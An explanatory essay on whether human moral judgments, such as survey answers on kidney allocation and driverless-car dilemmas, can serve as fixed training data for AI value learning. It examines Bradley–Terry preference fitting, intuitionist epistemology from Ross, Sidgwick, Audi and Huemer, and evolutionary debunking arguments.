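# Whether human moral intuitions can serve as fixed data for AI value learning

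## What it means to use moral intuitions as fixed data

In value learning, an AI system infers its goals or standards from human behaviour or judgments, so programmers need not write them out by hand. Nate Soares gave the usual reason for this approach in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he argues that even a superintelligent machine does what its program specifies, and that a formal specification may fit badly with what people intended. If nobody can write human values down well enough, perhaps a system can learn them from examples.

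Many of the examples are people's moral verdicts, such as which of two patients should get a kidney or whom a driverless car should spare. Training adjusts the system until its output matches these verdicts, and any mismatch counts as an error in the system, never in the verdict. Whether human moral judgments can fill this role depends partly on what justifies a moral belief, which is a philosophical question, and partly on what people do when asked for a moral opinion, which is an experimental one.

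### Intuitions, answers and outputs

AI value learning is part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles on value alignment and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Because researchers in the field use terms loosely, a few need defining first.

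A moral intuition is a moral judgment that seems true to a person without her inferring it, at that moment, from her other beliefs. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, gives the example of torturing a cat, which he judges wrong without consulting his other beliefs. On his account, an intuition may take time to form if the case is complicated, may have been shaped by upbringing or moral theory, and may be false. The judgment that killing people is wrong is an intuition if a person finds it immediately compelling, but not if she deduces it from the premise that God forbids killing.

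Other writers define intuition differently. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) follows recent moral psychology in using the word only for judgments that are automatic and confident, which excludes slow reflection and guesses. According to Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, many philosophers think of an intuition as a seeming rather than a belief. On that view, a person can have an intuition and still reject it, just as she can see a stick in water as bent without believing that it is.

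An elicited judgment is a person's answer to a moral question in a survey, a rating task or an interview. It may reflect an intuition, the conclusion of an argument or a guess, and the recorded answer looks the same in each case. The judgment becomes a label when researchers use it as the correct answer in training or testing a system.

Finally, a learned judgment is a moral verdict that a model produces after training on human text, labels or choices. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) examines whether researchers can draw such verdicts out of language models without supplying any human labels. "Elicitation" here means getting verdicts from a model, not surveying people, so the results are learned judgments even though the model was trained on human writing.

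### From answers to decisions

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, carried out the basic procedure from start to finish. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm works out the swaps. When several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, the team used ordinary people's moral judgments to break the tie.

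To choose cases, the team first asked a hundred online participants to each list four attributes of patients that an allocation policy ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something that ought to count, health behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, general health 44 times, and having dependents 18 times. The team kept the top three and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients. The designers had therefore settled a lot before anyone compared two patients. They had left out dependents, and their survey had mentioned age as an example, which they admit probably pushed people towards it.

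A new group of 289 participants then considered all 28 possible pairs of these patients and chose who should get the only kidney in each, which gave 8,092 choices. Participants picked the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0 percent of the comparisons that included her. They picked the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer in 6.4 percent of that patient's comparisons.

The third step turns the answers into scores. Freedman and her colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests between pairs. In the form that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, apply to kidney patients, each patient's score is a weighted sum of his or her features. The model then sets the log-odds of choosing A over B (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equal to the weighted difference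 of their features:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on one feature, and w₁ is the weight of that feature.

In an invented case with two features, each dependent has a weight of 0.5 and each year of life gained from the transplant has a weight of 0.1. Patient A has 2 dependents and would gain 10 years, so A scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 15 years, so B scores 1.5. A's score is 0.5 higher, so the odds in favour of A are e to the power 0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, and the probability of choosing A is 1.65 / 2.65, or about 0.62. Under these weights, one dependent counts as much as five years of life gained, so B would have to gain 20 years to match A's score.

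In practice, a fitting program searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, and it usually cannot match them all. Freedman and her colleagues illustrate this with three patients. Of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best-fitting scores imply 64, 71 and 59. The program has only two free numbers with which to fit three frequencies, so it cannot match all three exactly, and it treats the differences as error in the fit. It has no way to mark the 58 people's judgment about b and c as mistaken. Treating a judgment as a fixed datum therefore means that the learning process must fit it and may not revise it.

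The last step is to give the scores to the algorithm that makes decisions. Freedman's team used them only to break ties between solutions that helped the maximum number of patients, because nobody had asked participants whether one young patient outweighs two old ones. In five-year simulations, the adapted and ordinary algorithms both matched about 62 percent of patient–donor pairs, but the adapted one matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. The team presents this as a proof of concept and does not recommend its weights for real patients.

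Other groups have run much the same procedure on a far larger scale. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model to each voter's comparisons, merged the individual models into one, and applied a voting rule to whatever dilemma the car might face. The method is still in use. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Bradley–Terry weights on 24 moral features for each of 137 countries, estimated from the same website's data, to predict what each country would choose in dilemmas that no visitor saw.

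A figure like 0.62 predicts that people will choose A over B in about 62 of every hundred choices. But an algorithm that ranks patients by score gives the kidney to A every time, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes for the Freedman study, and the other 38 choices have no effect. The figure also doesn't measure how much better it is to save A. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues say something similar about their own scores. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed, so the matches in their system depended almost entirely on the ranking.

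### What "fixed" can mean

Calling a judgment "fixed" can mean that the learner may not revise it, that it needs no support, or that it does not change over time. Each of these properties can hold without the others, but people easily confuse them, partly because of the word "data".

How engineers build a learner determines whether it may revise a judgment. Freedman's team collected its answers in 2016 and 2017. A system that fits those answers today must match them even if every participant has since changed their mind, and even if the answers badly need justification.

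Whether a belief needs support is a question about its justification. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that the duty to keep promises is self-evident and requires no proof. Bedke notes that Ross also thought such truths may become evident to us only once we reach a certain moral maturity. So a woman's judgment may change between the ages of ten and thirty, even though the proposition she comes to see as true never needed an argument. An engineer could also build a system that discounts the label she gives when it clashes with many others.

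The stability of a moral judgment over time is a psychological fact and does not support the judgment. A man may have believed since childhood that patients of another race deserve less care, but designers can still exclude that belief from the data. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions, partly because most participants thought it an unacceptable basis for prioritizing patients.

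Ross called the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense perceptions in natural science. The comparison is a good one, but it does not imply that intuitions are fixed data, because scientists discard observations when they have reason to. Bedke sets out a view of intuitions as seemings, on which an intuition supports a belief only until something stronger counts against it.

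### The argument for fixed data

Engineers seldom explain why a learner should take human moral judgments as given, and much of their reasoning is implicit in how they build their systems. Keswani and colleagues observe that the standard approach is to ask people for their moral preferences once, which presupposes that those preferences are "static targets". The full argument for taking the judgments as given needs seven premises.

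1. A value learner needs a standard that it does not set for itself.
2. Human moral judgments are the best such standard available.
3. These judgments need no further support.
4. They express what the people who make them value.
5. People give the same judgments when someone asks them again.
6. The judgments can all be satisfied together.
7. A trained model reproduces them faithfully.

Therefore a value learner should treat human moral judgments as fixed data, which it must fit and may not revise.

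The conclusion is about how to build a learner, but two of the premises use "fixed" in its other senses. One premise is that the judgments need no support, and the other is that they stay the same. This shift in meaning can mislead an engineer who has frozen a dataset into feeling that its contents are settled, when she has only prevented her program from revising them.

It is hard to find anyone who accepts every premise on the list. Cecchini and colleagues come closer than most, because they argue openly for aligning AI with moral intuitions. They claim that strong, confident moral judgments tend to be stable over time and across circumstances, and infer that such judgments reflect people's core values. They also face the objection, which they sum up as "garbage in, garbage out", that an accurately recorded intuition can still be racist or misinformed. In response, they propose collecting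 intuitions under conditions that reduce bias, then asking for reasons to support them before building them into policy. This is sensible, and it gives up the premise that the judgments need no further support.

Using moral intuitions as fixed data appeals to engineers because they don't have to settle moral philosophy first. Noothigattu and colleagues call the lack of a formal statement of true ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and claim that aggregating people's opinions avoids it. Freedman and colleagues describe the problems with programming in a moral theory instead. Ethicists support many different theories, the theories are too vague to implement, and an innocent-looking rule such as minimising harm might lead a computer to conclude that it should kill everybody. Surveys also look democratic, and Noothigattu's team, following Vincent Conitzer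 and others, hopes that individuals' moral mistakes will cancel out in the aggregate. They will if the mistakes are scattered, but aggregation won't remove a prejudice that most of the respondents share.

Fixed data also give engineers a way to measure a system's moral judgment. Once they treat the labels as correct, they can score the system by how often it matches the labels in a held-out set, which takes minutes. Tests of existing models also rely on this kind of data. According to *Position* (2026), researchers have widely adopted questionnaires from moral psychology to assess how AI models behave.

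The conclusion follows only if all seven premises hold, but the consequences of a failure depend on which premise fails. If the judgments do need support, a system that merely fits them inherits any errors in them, and its accuracy on held-out answers will not reveal those errors. If the answers express haste or confusion rather than values, the system learns that haste or confusion. If people change their answers, as the participants of Keswani and colleagues did about 6 to 20 percent of the time, someone must use something other than the answers themselves to decide which one the system should follow.

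Conflict among the judgments has a similar effect. No system can satisfy two incompatible judgments, so a rule from outside the data has to determine which one to follow. Freedman and colleagues concede that their own method has this problem, because human moral judgments are inconsistent within and between people, and a learning system can at best predict some of them.

If a model fails to reproduce human judgments faithfully, the fault lies in the model, and the judgments themselves may be sound. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the language models it compares with human respondents can appear aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. Better training might fix that, but it would not make an unjustified human judgment justified.

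The first two premises are harder to give up than the others. Without an outside standard, a learner could count anything it did as a success, and anyone who denies that human judgments are the best standard available has to name a better one. Someone who keeps both premises but drops one of the others can still use human judgments as evidence that is weighed and sometimes overruled. Many moral philosophers already use judgments this way when they adjust principles and judgments to each other until the two fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

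## Whether moral intuitions are self-evident

The argument for treating moral judgments as fixed data includes the premise that they need no further support. The best-known defence of such a premise comes from the intuitionists, a line of mostly British moral philosophers that began around 1700. They held that some moral truths are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are, and so need no proof. If survey answers were self-evident in this way, an engineer could reasonably forbid a system to revise them. But the leading intuitionists considered far fewer judgments self-evident than the engineer would need.

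### What self-evidence is

Robert Audi, a philosopher who has done much to revive intuitionism, calls a truth self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and believing it on the basis of that understanding is enough to know it. Bedke treats this as the standard account. Self-evidence in this sense is a property of the proposition, not of anyone's state of mind, so a truth can't be self-evident to one person and not to another, though one of them may understand it badly.

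Obviousness varies from person to person and often rests on experience. It is obvious that a dropped stone will fall, but people know this from watching things fall. Audi's example of a proposition that is self-evident but not obvious is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. It sounds false until one thinks of a woman who carries her daughter's embryo, and then one can see that it is true without looking for actual cases.

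Wide acceptance also doesn't make a claim self-evident. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. But Sarah McGrath points out, in a passage Bedke quotes, that someone might understand this claim perfectly and not be justified in believing it, presumably because they have never heard what smoking does to the body.

A self-evident truth also does not have to be innate. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, compares moral learning with arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. He thinks people likewise first see that keeping a particular promise tends to be right, and only later grasp the general principle.

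Certainty and self-evidence also don't always occur together. Someone may know a self-evident truth while holding a philosophical theory on which no truths are self-evident. A falsehood can feel just as compelling as a self-evident truth. In *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, Stratton-Lake (2016) reports that he still has a very strong intuition that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, even though he knows this is false because every natural number pairs off with its double, with none left over.

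Earlier intuitionists tended to say that anyone who understands a self-evident truth must believe it. But many philosophers who seem to understand the supposed moral axioms reject them. Audi says only that understanding such a truth justifies believing it, so a person may believe it only after long reflection, or never. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification* he adds that people can rationally dispute a self-evident proposition.

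Audi also allows arguments for self-evident propositions, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Good in the Right* identifies as his main departure from Ross. Ross wrote that his principles of duty "cannot be proved", but a claim that needs no proof may still have one. According to *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant*, Audi suggests that Ross's duties are self-evident but also have a basis in Kant's categorical imperative, chiefly the version about respect for humanity, and that deriving them from it can increase their justification. If argument can strengthen the justification for a self-evident principle, it is hard to see why argument could never weaken it.

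### Principles and verdicts

Ross thought that seven kinds of duty were self-evident: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act and would settle the matter if nothing counted against it. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and come across the victims of an accident, I ought to stop and help. I still have a prima facie duty to keep my promise, but the duty to help outweighs it.

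Ross holds that what a person ought to do, all things considered, is not self-evident, for two reasons. Most acts have some features that count for them and others that count against them, and no principle determines how to weigh these. Any act also has effects on other people that nobody can foresee. So a judgment about what to do in a particular case is a considered opinion and, he says, "never more". He compares it to a judgment of how beautiful a poem is.

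This matters for value learning because most labels are judgments about particular cases. Ross could accept as self-evident that adding ten years to a patient's life counts in favour of giving her a kidney, but a label records only the verdict that she should get the kidney and the other patient should not. The statistical model then estimates the weights of such considerations from many labels, and Bedke notes that Ross expressly denied that the weights of duties are self-evident.

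Some intuitionists went further, including H. A. Prichard, who thought in 1912 that a person can apprehend a particular obligation as immediately as she apprehends that a three-sided figure must have three angles. His view is the best starting point for someone who wants to call a kidney label self-evident, but that person would still have to explain how weighing age against drinking, on which sensible people differ, resembles counting the angles of a triangle.

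### Sidgwick's four conditions

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, agreed that there are self-evident moral truths, but he thought people were easily mistaken about which ones they were. He set out four conditions and claimed that a proposition meeting all of them completely would have the highest certainty attainable. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, reads the conditions as ways of catching errors. On his reading, meeting them gives a proposition no extra support.

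One moral intuition is the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for fun. Another is the verdict that a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day should get a kidney ahead of a 70-year-old who has one drink a month, which is the kind of verdict Freedman and her colleagues collected.

Sidgwick wanted the terms to be clear and precise, because everybody can agree with a vague statement while interpreting it differently. The principle about pain is unclear about cases such as boxing, practical jokes and very hot chillies. A clearer version is "it is wrong to cause serious pain to an unwilling victim merely for amusement". The kidney verdict describes the patients with numbers, which makes that part more precise than most moral claims, but the meaning of "should" is less clear. A participant may be thinking about who deserves the kidney, who would benefit more from it, or which rule a hospital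 ought to follow.

He also required careful reflection, since people can mistake strong feelings, or opinions they have heard all their lives, for intuitions. Sidgwick notes that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although custom is the only authority on politeness. Skelton adds that this reflection includes asking what caused the intuition. The principle about pain passes this test fairly well. Disgust at cruelty is part of the reaction, but the victim's pain still seems to count when one sets the disgust aside. Custom can't explain all of it either, given that crowds once paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear. In the kidney case, participants could easily mistake their disapproval of drinkers for a judgment about fairness, and they have little reason to stop and check while working through one pair of patients after another.

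The next requirement is that intuitions must not contradict one another, because if two do, at least one is false. Even the principle about pain can conflict with another that Sidgwick took as self-evident, that a rational being should aim at good generally. Suppose that a prisoner's pain amounts to 100 units of harm, and that 200 spectators would each get one unit of amusement from it. The general good then favours the spectacle by 100 units, but the principle about pain forbids it. A single kidney verdict has nothing to contradict, but the person who gives it has other beliefs that it may conflict with. If she also thinks that people who damage their own health should not go ahead of others, she has to say how many years of age outweigh a given number of drinks.

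Finally, Sidgwick required the absence of disagreement. Truth is the same for every mind, so if someone denies what I affirm, one of us is wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect her of error than myself, I should stop being confident. Almost everyone accepts the principle about pain. The exceptions include error theorists, who think that all moral claims are false, and their dissent has nothing to do with pain in particular. The kidney verdict meets this condition less well. Some participants in Freedman's study chose against even the most popular patient, and the data give no reason to think that they were more careless than the others.

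On Skelton's reading, Sidgwick thought that a lack of agreement about a moral judgment is a warning, but that agreement adds no support. If so, a large majority in a voting system for machine ethics would not support the judgment it favors. This view seems too strict, because agreement is surely evidence if many people reach the same judgment independently and each is somewhat reliable. But designers would need to show that both conditions hold, which they can't do by counting labels.

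### Hurka's objections to Sidgwick

Sidgwick concluded that ordinary moral rules fail his conditions and that the principles behind utilitarianism meet them. He argued that everyone accepts "you ought to keep your promises" as long as it stays vague. Once someone makes it precise by adding exceptions (for example, if the promisee has died or circumstances have changed completely), people disagree and the rule no longer looks self-evident.

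According to Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, this argument is unfair, largely because Sidgwick lacked Ross's idea of a prima facie duty. Sidgwick treated a conflict between two duties as a contradiction that only exceptions could remove. But "my promise counts in favour of meeting my friend" and "their injuries count in favour of helping them" are both true at the scene of the accident. The principle about pain avoids contradiction in the same way if it means only that a victim's pain always counts heavily against the spectacle.

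Hurka also finds a double standard in Sidgwick's argument. Sidgwick objected that nobody can weigh duties against each other precisely, yet he admitted that nobody can compare pleasures precisely either, and treated this as a mere inconvenience for his own theory. He also had little evidence of agreement. He cited two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, and Kant accepted only a weaker duty of benevolence that other duties can override. Sidgwick was sure that a "plain man" would reject seeking his own happiness at the cost of another person's greater happiness, but Hurka points out that he hadn't surveyed people's opinions.

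Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence changes meaning between his premises and his conclusion. Most people will accept the axiom if it means that other people's good is one thing that counts, but utilitarianism doesn't follow from that. Utilitarianism does follow if the axiom means that the greatest total good always decides, but most people will reject that version because it would permit killing one innocent person for a slightly greater benefit to others.

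None of this discredits the four conditions, and Hurka thinks one of Sidgwick's challenges is serious. The challenge is that if people can just see that harming is wrong, they should also be able to see exactly what harming is, but philosophers have argued about that for decades without settling it. Hurka suspects that this challenge may apply to every claim of self-evident moral knowledge, including utilitarian ones. Even the axioms Sidgwick kept would be of little use as labels, since by his own account they are too abstract to determine what anyone should do in a particular case.

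Hurka also notices that a person who works through four checks is no longer just seeing a truth immediately. *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism* raises a similar worry about Audi's view: if an intuition needs reflection before it justifies anything, the justification may depend on inference, or on a further belief that reflection is reliable.

### From "it seems true" to "I am justified"

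Bedke reports that most recent intuitionists avoid relying on self-evidence. One reason, according to Stratton-Lake, is that understanding a claim is not normally evidence that it is true, so "because I understand it" is a strange answer when someone is asked why she believes that promises bind. Understanding may be enough when a claim is true by definition, as with "a vixen is female", but few people think moral principles are true in this way. Stratton-Lake instead looks for justification in the intuition itself, understood as the experience of a proposition's seeming true.

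Michael Huemer, another contemporary intuitionist, connects this experience with justification through a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism. According to this principle, if something seems true to you and you believe it on that basis, your belief has some justification, which stronger considerations can defeat. People already treat memory and perception this way. I believe I locked the car because I seem to remember doing it, and without a reason for doubt, nobody asks me to prove first that my memory is sound. Huemer also argues that critics can't reject the principle without relying on it, because they reject it based on what seems true to them.

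The main objection to Huemer's principle is that it counts too many beliefs as justified. Bedke imagines an evil demon that deceives people about everything. Their beliefs would still be justified on the principle, although none of their seemings matched reality. Critics such as Peter Markie hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. In a more realistic case, a man grew up among racists and their prejudices seem true to him. Huemer's principle gives his beliefs some justification too.

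A defender can reply that the justification is slight and that the man would lose it as soon as he considered the matter properly. This reply is fair for a theory of human belief, but it doesn't support treating intuitions as fixed data, because a system that may not revise its labels must keep a label even after the justification for it is lost. Even if we accept Huemer's principle in full, it gives intuitions only support that other evidence can defeat, which is a reason to build a learner that can discount a label.

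Surveys record people's answers, which may not match how a case seems to them. Stratton-Lake suspects that many committed consequentialists, who judge acts purely by their results, still have intuitions that conflict with their theory. If one of them is asked whether she may kill one person to save five, she might answer from her intuition or from her theory, so two people with the same intuition can give opposite answers.

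### From a person's seeming to a machine's label

Suppose a participant has thought hard about two patients, understands what is at stake, and sees clearly that one of them should get the kidney. Audi would look for her justification in her understanding, and Huemer would look for it in how the matter seems to her. When she clicks on a patient, the data file records the two descriptions and her choice, but not her understanding or how the matter seemed to her.

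A program that fits weights to this file doesn't need to understand what a kidney is. A language model does more with the words, but Audi requires more still. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, he argues that basic comprehension of a sentence does not justify belief in the self-evident proposition it expresses. Perhaps the program has no beliefs to justify. The question is then whether the engineers who rely on it have justified beliefs, and they have the same data file but not the participant's insight.

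The natural defence is that people accept most of what they know on somebody else's word. Sidgwick himself says that general consent is practically the only evidence most people have for many important beliefs. A truth accepted on that ground is not self-evident to the person who accepts it, but Sidgwick sees nothing shameful in this, since even scientists trust that other experts have seen the evidence for themselves. An engineer could likewise accept labels by trusting that the participants have seen for themselves that they are true.

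This is a good defence of using labels but a weaker one of freezing them, because the value of testimony depends on who gives it. Sidgwick's scientists rely on experts who have examined the evidence and do not materially disagree, whereas most moral surveys recruit whoever is willing to answer. An engineer could instead pay ethicists or transplant doctors, who would at least know the relevant facts, but she would still need a way to tell whether their moral judgments were good. If a doctor predicts that a patient will live for ten years, anyone can wait and check whether the prediction was right. Ross points out that ethics has no such check, because people have no more direct way of finding out what is right than thinking about it.

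Moral expertise can still be real. An employer can check whether a judge knows the medical facts, has a personal stake, or contradicts herself from one day to the next, without knowing the right answer. Ross used a looser standard, the convictions of "the best people", which leaves a great deal to whoever decides who those people are. But he thought that some of their convictions are illusory, and that a philosopher should reject them when they clash with others that survive reflection better.

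### Arguments from the origin of intuitions

Even if an intuition gives a belief some support, that support might disappear once the person learns where the intuition came from. A man who reads the time off a wall clock is justified in believing that it is ten past four, until he learns that the clock stopped last week. He may be right, but he no longer has a reason to think so. According to debunking arguments, learning where our moral intuitions came from similarly undermines our reason to trust them.

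The best-known example is a pair of cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one, you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, though either act would save five people and kill one. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was direct and personal. Greene later argued that judgments against sacrificing one person for the greater good come largely from fast, automatic processes, and that consequentialist judgments come largely from slow reasoning.

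Peter Singer built a moral argument on these findings in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). It runs roughly as follows.

1. People reject pushing the man because of a quick emotional reaction to hands-on violence.
2. Humans evolved this reaction in small groups, where hitting, pushing and strangling were the ways to kill someone. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch.
3. Whether a killer uses his hands or a switch makes no moral difference.
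4. So the reaction responds to something that makes no moral difference, and people should give it no weight.
5. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not come from a reaction of this kind, so it survives.

Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that brain scans add no support to an argument like this. The argument depends on the claim that harming someone with one's hands is morally equivalent to doing so with a switch, which is an intuition people reach by thinking about cases, not a finding from the scans. Someone who already accepts the claim doesn't need the neuroscience, and someone who thinks that using a man's body to stop a trolley is worse than diverting it will reject the claim. Berker also doubted that the distinction between personal and impersonal harm matches the distinction between the two kinds of moral theory. Natural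 selection presumably shaped people's concern for the five as well.

Greene later accepted that science cannot yield a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but maintained that experiments still matter because they reveal what people's intuitions respond to. That seems right, though incomplete. A woman may sincerely believe that she chose the younger patient because he would live longer. If an experiment shows that she chooses whichever patient appears on the left, she has learned something she would probably never have discovered by reflection.

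Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is directed at a much wider target, realists, who hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.

1. Natural selection greatly influenced which things humans value, such as survival and the care of their own children.
2. If moral truths are independent of human attitudes, then either selection had some relation to those truths or it had none.
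3. If it had none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for human values to match the moral truth.
4. If it had one, presumably ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants. But there is a simpler explanation: parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to care.
5. So realists have no good account of why human values would be anywhere near the truth.

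Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truth depends in some way on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. She does not conclude that morality is an illusion. An engineer might welcome this view, since human attitudes would then be the right place to look for values. But the engineer would need attitudes that people really hold, and a hurried survey answer may not express one.

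Sidgwick anticipated arguments of this type, writing that no theory of the origin of moral beliefs had ever shown that the causes of his axioms tended to make them false. The stopped clock suggests that he set the standard too low. Its lack of connection with the time is enough to undermine a belief that depends on it, even though nothing about the clock makes it favour wrong answers over right ones on any given occasion.

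Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) examines how many of our moral beliefs such arguments would undermine. Kahane finds two premises in each of them: that some process explains a belief, and that the process does not track the truth. The second premise makes sense only if there is an independent truth to track, so the argument does not work against someone who, like Street, thinks that attitudes determine moral truth. Kahane also warns that arguments aimed at a few intuitions tend to spread to the rest. Evolution explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they recoil from pushing a man off a bridge. A utilitarian who dismisses the recoil only because of its origin therefore risks having to dismiss the belief that pain is bad, which utilitarianism depends on.

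Singer saw the danger and compared the judgment about five deaths with Sidgwick's axioms, which he thought people might reach through reason without help from evolution. Huemer sorts intuitions differently. According to Bedke, he holds that culture, evolutionary pressure, self-interest and strong emotion can all distort an intuition, but he remains an intuitionist. Both philosophers trust some intuitions enough to use them as grounds for rejecting others.

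Narrow debunking arguments seem more useful to anyone who collects moral labels, because Street's argument, if it works, applies equally to every answer and gives no reason to prefer one to another. A discovery about what caused particular answers can count against them when people agree, on reflection, that the cause should make no difference. Freedman and her colleagues came close to applying this test in advance when they left race out of their descriptions of patients. They could do so only because they had a second moral judgment, that race should not count, to set against people's judgments about the patients.

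## Natural inclinations and the charge of circularity

An engineer might hope to sort good data from bad using facts about human nature, instead of setting one moral judgment against another, as Freedman and her colleagues did with race. People almost everywhere look after their children, seek company and try to find things out. If these inclinations belong to human nature, perhaps they show what is good for human beings, much as a plant's growth towards a window shows that it needs light. A system could then learn values from what people pursue, even if nobody had ever grasped a self-evident moral truth.

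The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome made this appeal to nature central to their ethics, and Thomas Aquinas gave it its most influential form in the thirteenth century. Sidgwick thought that anyone who looked to human nature for moral guidance would either argue in a circle or learn nothing about what to do.

### Sidgwick's objection

Suppose a nurse at the end of a double shift wants to go home and sleep, but also to stay with a frightened patient. A friend advises her to follow her nature. The advice doesn't help her choose, because tiredness and sympathy are both natural.

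Sidgwick thinks that the advice fails whenever people need it. Set out as premises, his argument is this:

1. Suppose that what reason requires of people is to follow nature.
2. In one sense every impulse is natural, so following nature in that sense excludes nothing.
3. People ask what they ought to do only when their impulses conflict.
4. So the instruction to follow nature can guide them only if some impulses count as natural and others do not.
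5. If the natural impulses are the ones that reason approves, people must know what reason approves before they can know what is natural.
6. But what reason approves, on the opening assumption, is following nature.
7. So people are back at the instruction they started with.

The point that every impulse is natural is old. In his eighteenth-century *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Joseph Butler observes that anger and parents' affection for their children are equally natural in this sense, so a person can follow her nature and go against it in the same act. The claim about conflict is slightly too strong, since someone with only one impulse can still wonder whether to act on it, but the argument depends only on conflicts being common, which they are.

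The argument is circular only if people need reason's approval to identify the natural impulses. Someone who could identify them another way, such as by counting how many people have them, would avoid the circularity.

### Definitions of "natural"

Sidgwick looks at several definitions of "natural" that might do this. If it means common, the natural impulses are the ones most people have. But he points out that some impulses everyone admires, such as the love of knowledge and enthusiastic philanthropy, are rarer than impulses everyone thinks lower. For example, spite is probably more common than devotion to famine relief.

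The same examples count against defining natural inclinations as the original ones, because philanthropy and the love of knowledge also appeared late in human history. Sidgwick sees no reason to assume that nature prefers what came first.

Others call an impulse natural if human will and social institutions did not produce it. That would rule out much decent behaviour, such as waiting one's turn or feeling bad about letting down a stranger. Sidgwick accepts that society produces harmful impulses too, but says that people can tell them from helpful ones only by their effects, and calling an impulse "natural" does not help with that.

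The human body settles very little about what people should do, though it seems a more solid guide. People can infer from their digestive system that they should eat, and from their muscles that they should move. But they usually want to know how much to eat and what to do with their strength, and they can't infer that from anatomy.

Social roles such as father, neighbour and citizen have a similar problem. The duties that custom attaches to them feel natural to people who haven't thought about it, but custom once gave husbands control of their wives' property. Sidgwick thinks that deciding which customary duties really bind requires either a view about the ultimate good of society or a moral intuition. He rejects even more firmly the idea that evolution shows people what to aim at. Even if life is bound to develop in a certain direction, he argues, that is no reason to spend one's own life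 speeding it up.

These definitions avoid the circle, because a researcher can find out how common or old an impulse is without knowing whether it is good. But she still needs a reason to think that common or old impulses are good, and the counterexamples suggest that there isn't one. Sidgwick relies on moral judgments here, since he assumes that philanthropy is admirable, but his opponents rely on them too. Hardly anyone who recommends following nature would give up philanthropy on learning that it is rare.

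Sidgwick allows one exception. If nature shows signs of design, people might discover what kind of life the designer intended for them. Without design, he says, knowledge of nature can limit what people sensibly aim at, but it cannot give them their aims.

### The Stoics and Butler

Sidgwick thought that even powerful minds miss circles of this kind because the statements in them look self-evident. He called such statements sham axioms, which seem certain only because they affirm that it is right to do what it is right to do. One of his examples is the principle that the higher part of our nature should govern the lower. The higher part is reason, and acting rationally means doing what one sees to be right, so the principle amounts to saying that one should do what one sees to be right. Another is that everyone should get what is his own, where "his own" means what he ought to have.

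"Give the kidney to the patient who deserves it most" would also be a sham axiom if "deserves it" meant only "ought to get it". It might seem to do well on Sidgwick's four conditions for self-evidence, since nobody would dispute it and it contradicts nothing. But it doesn't help anyone choose between two patients.

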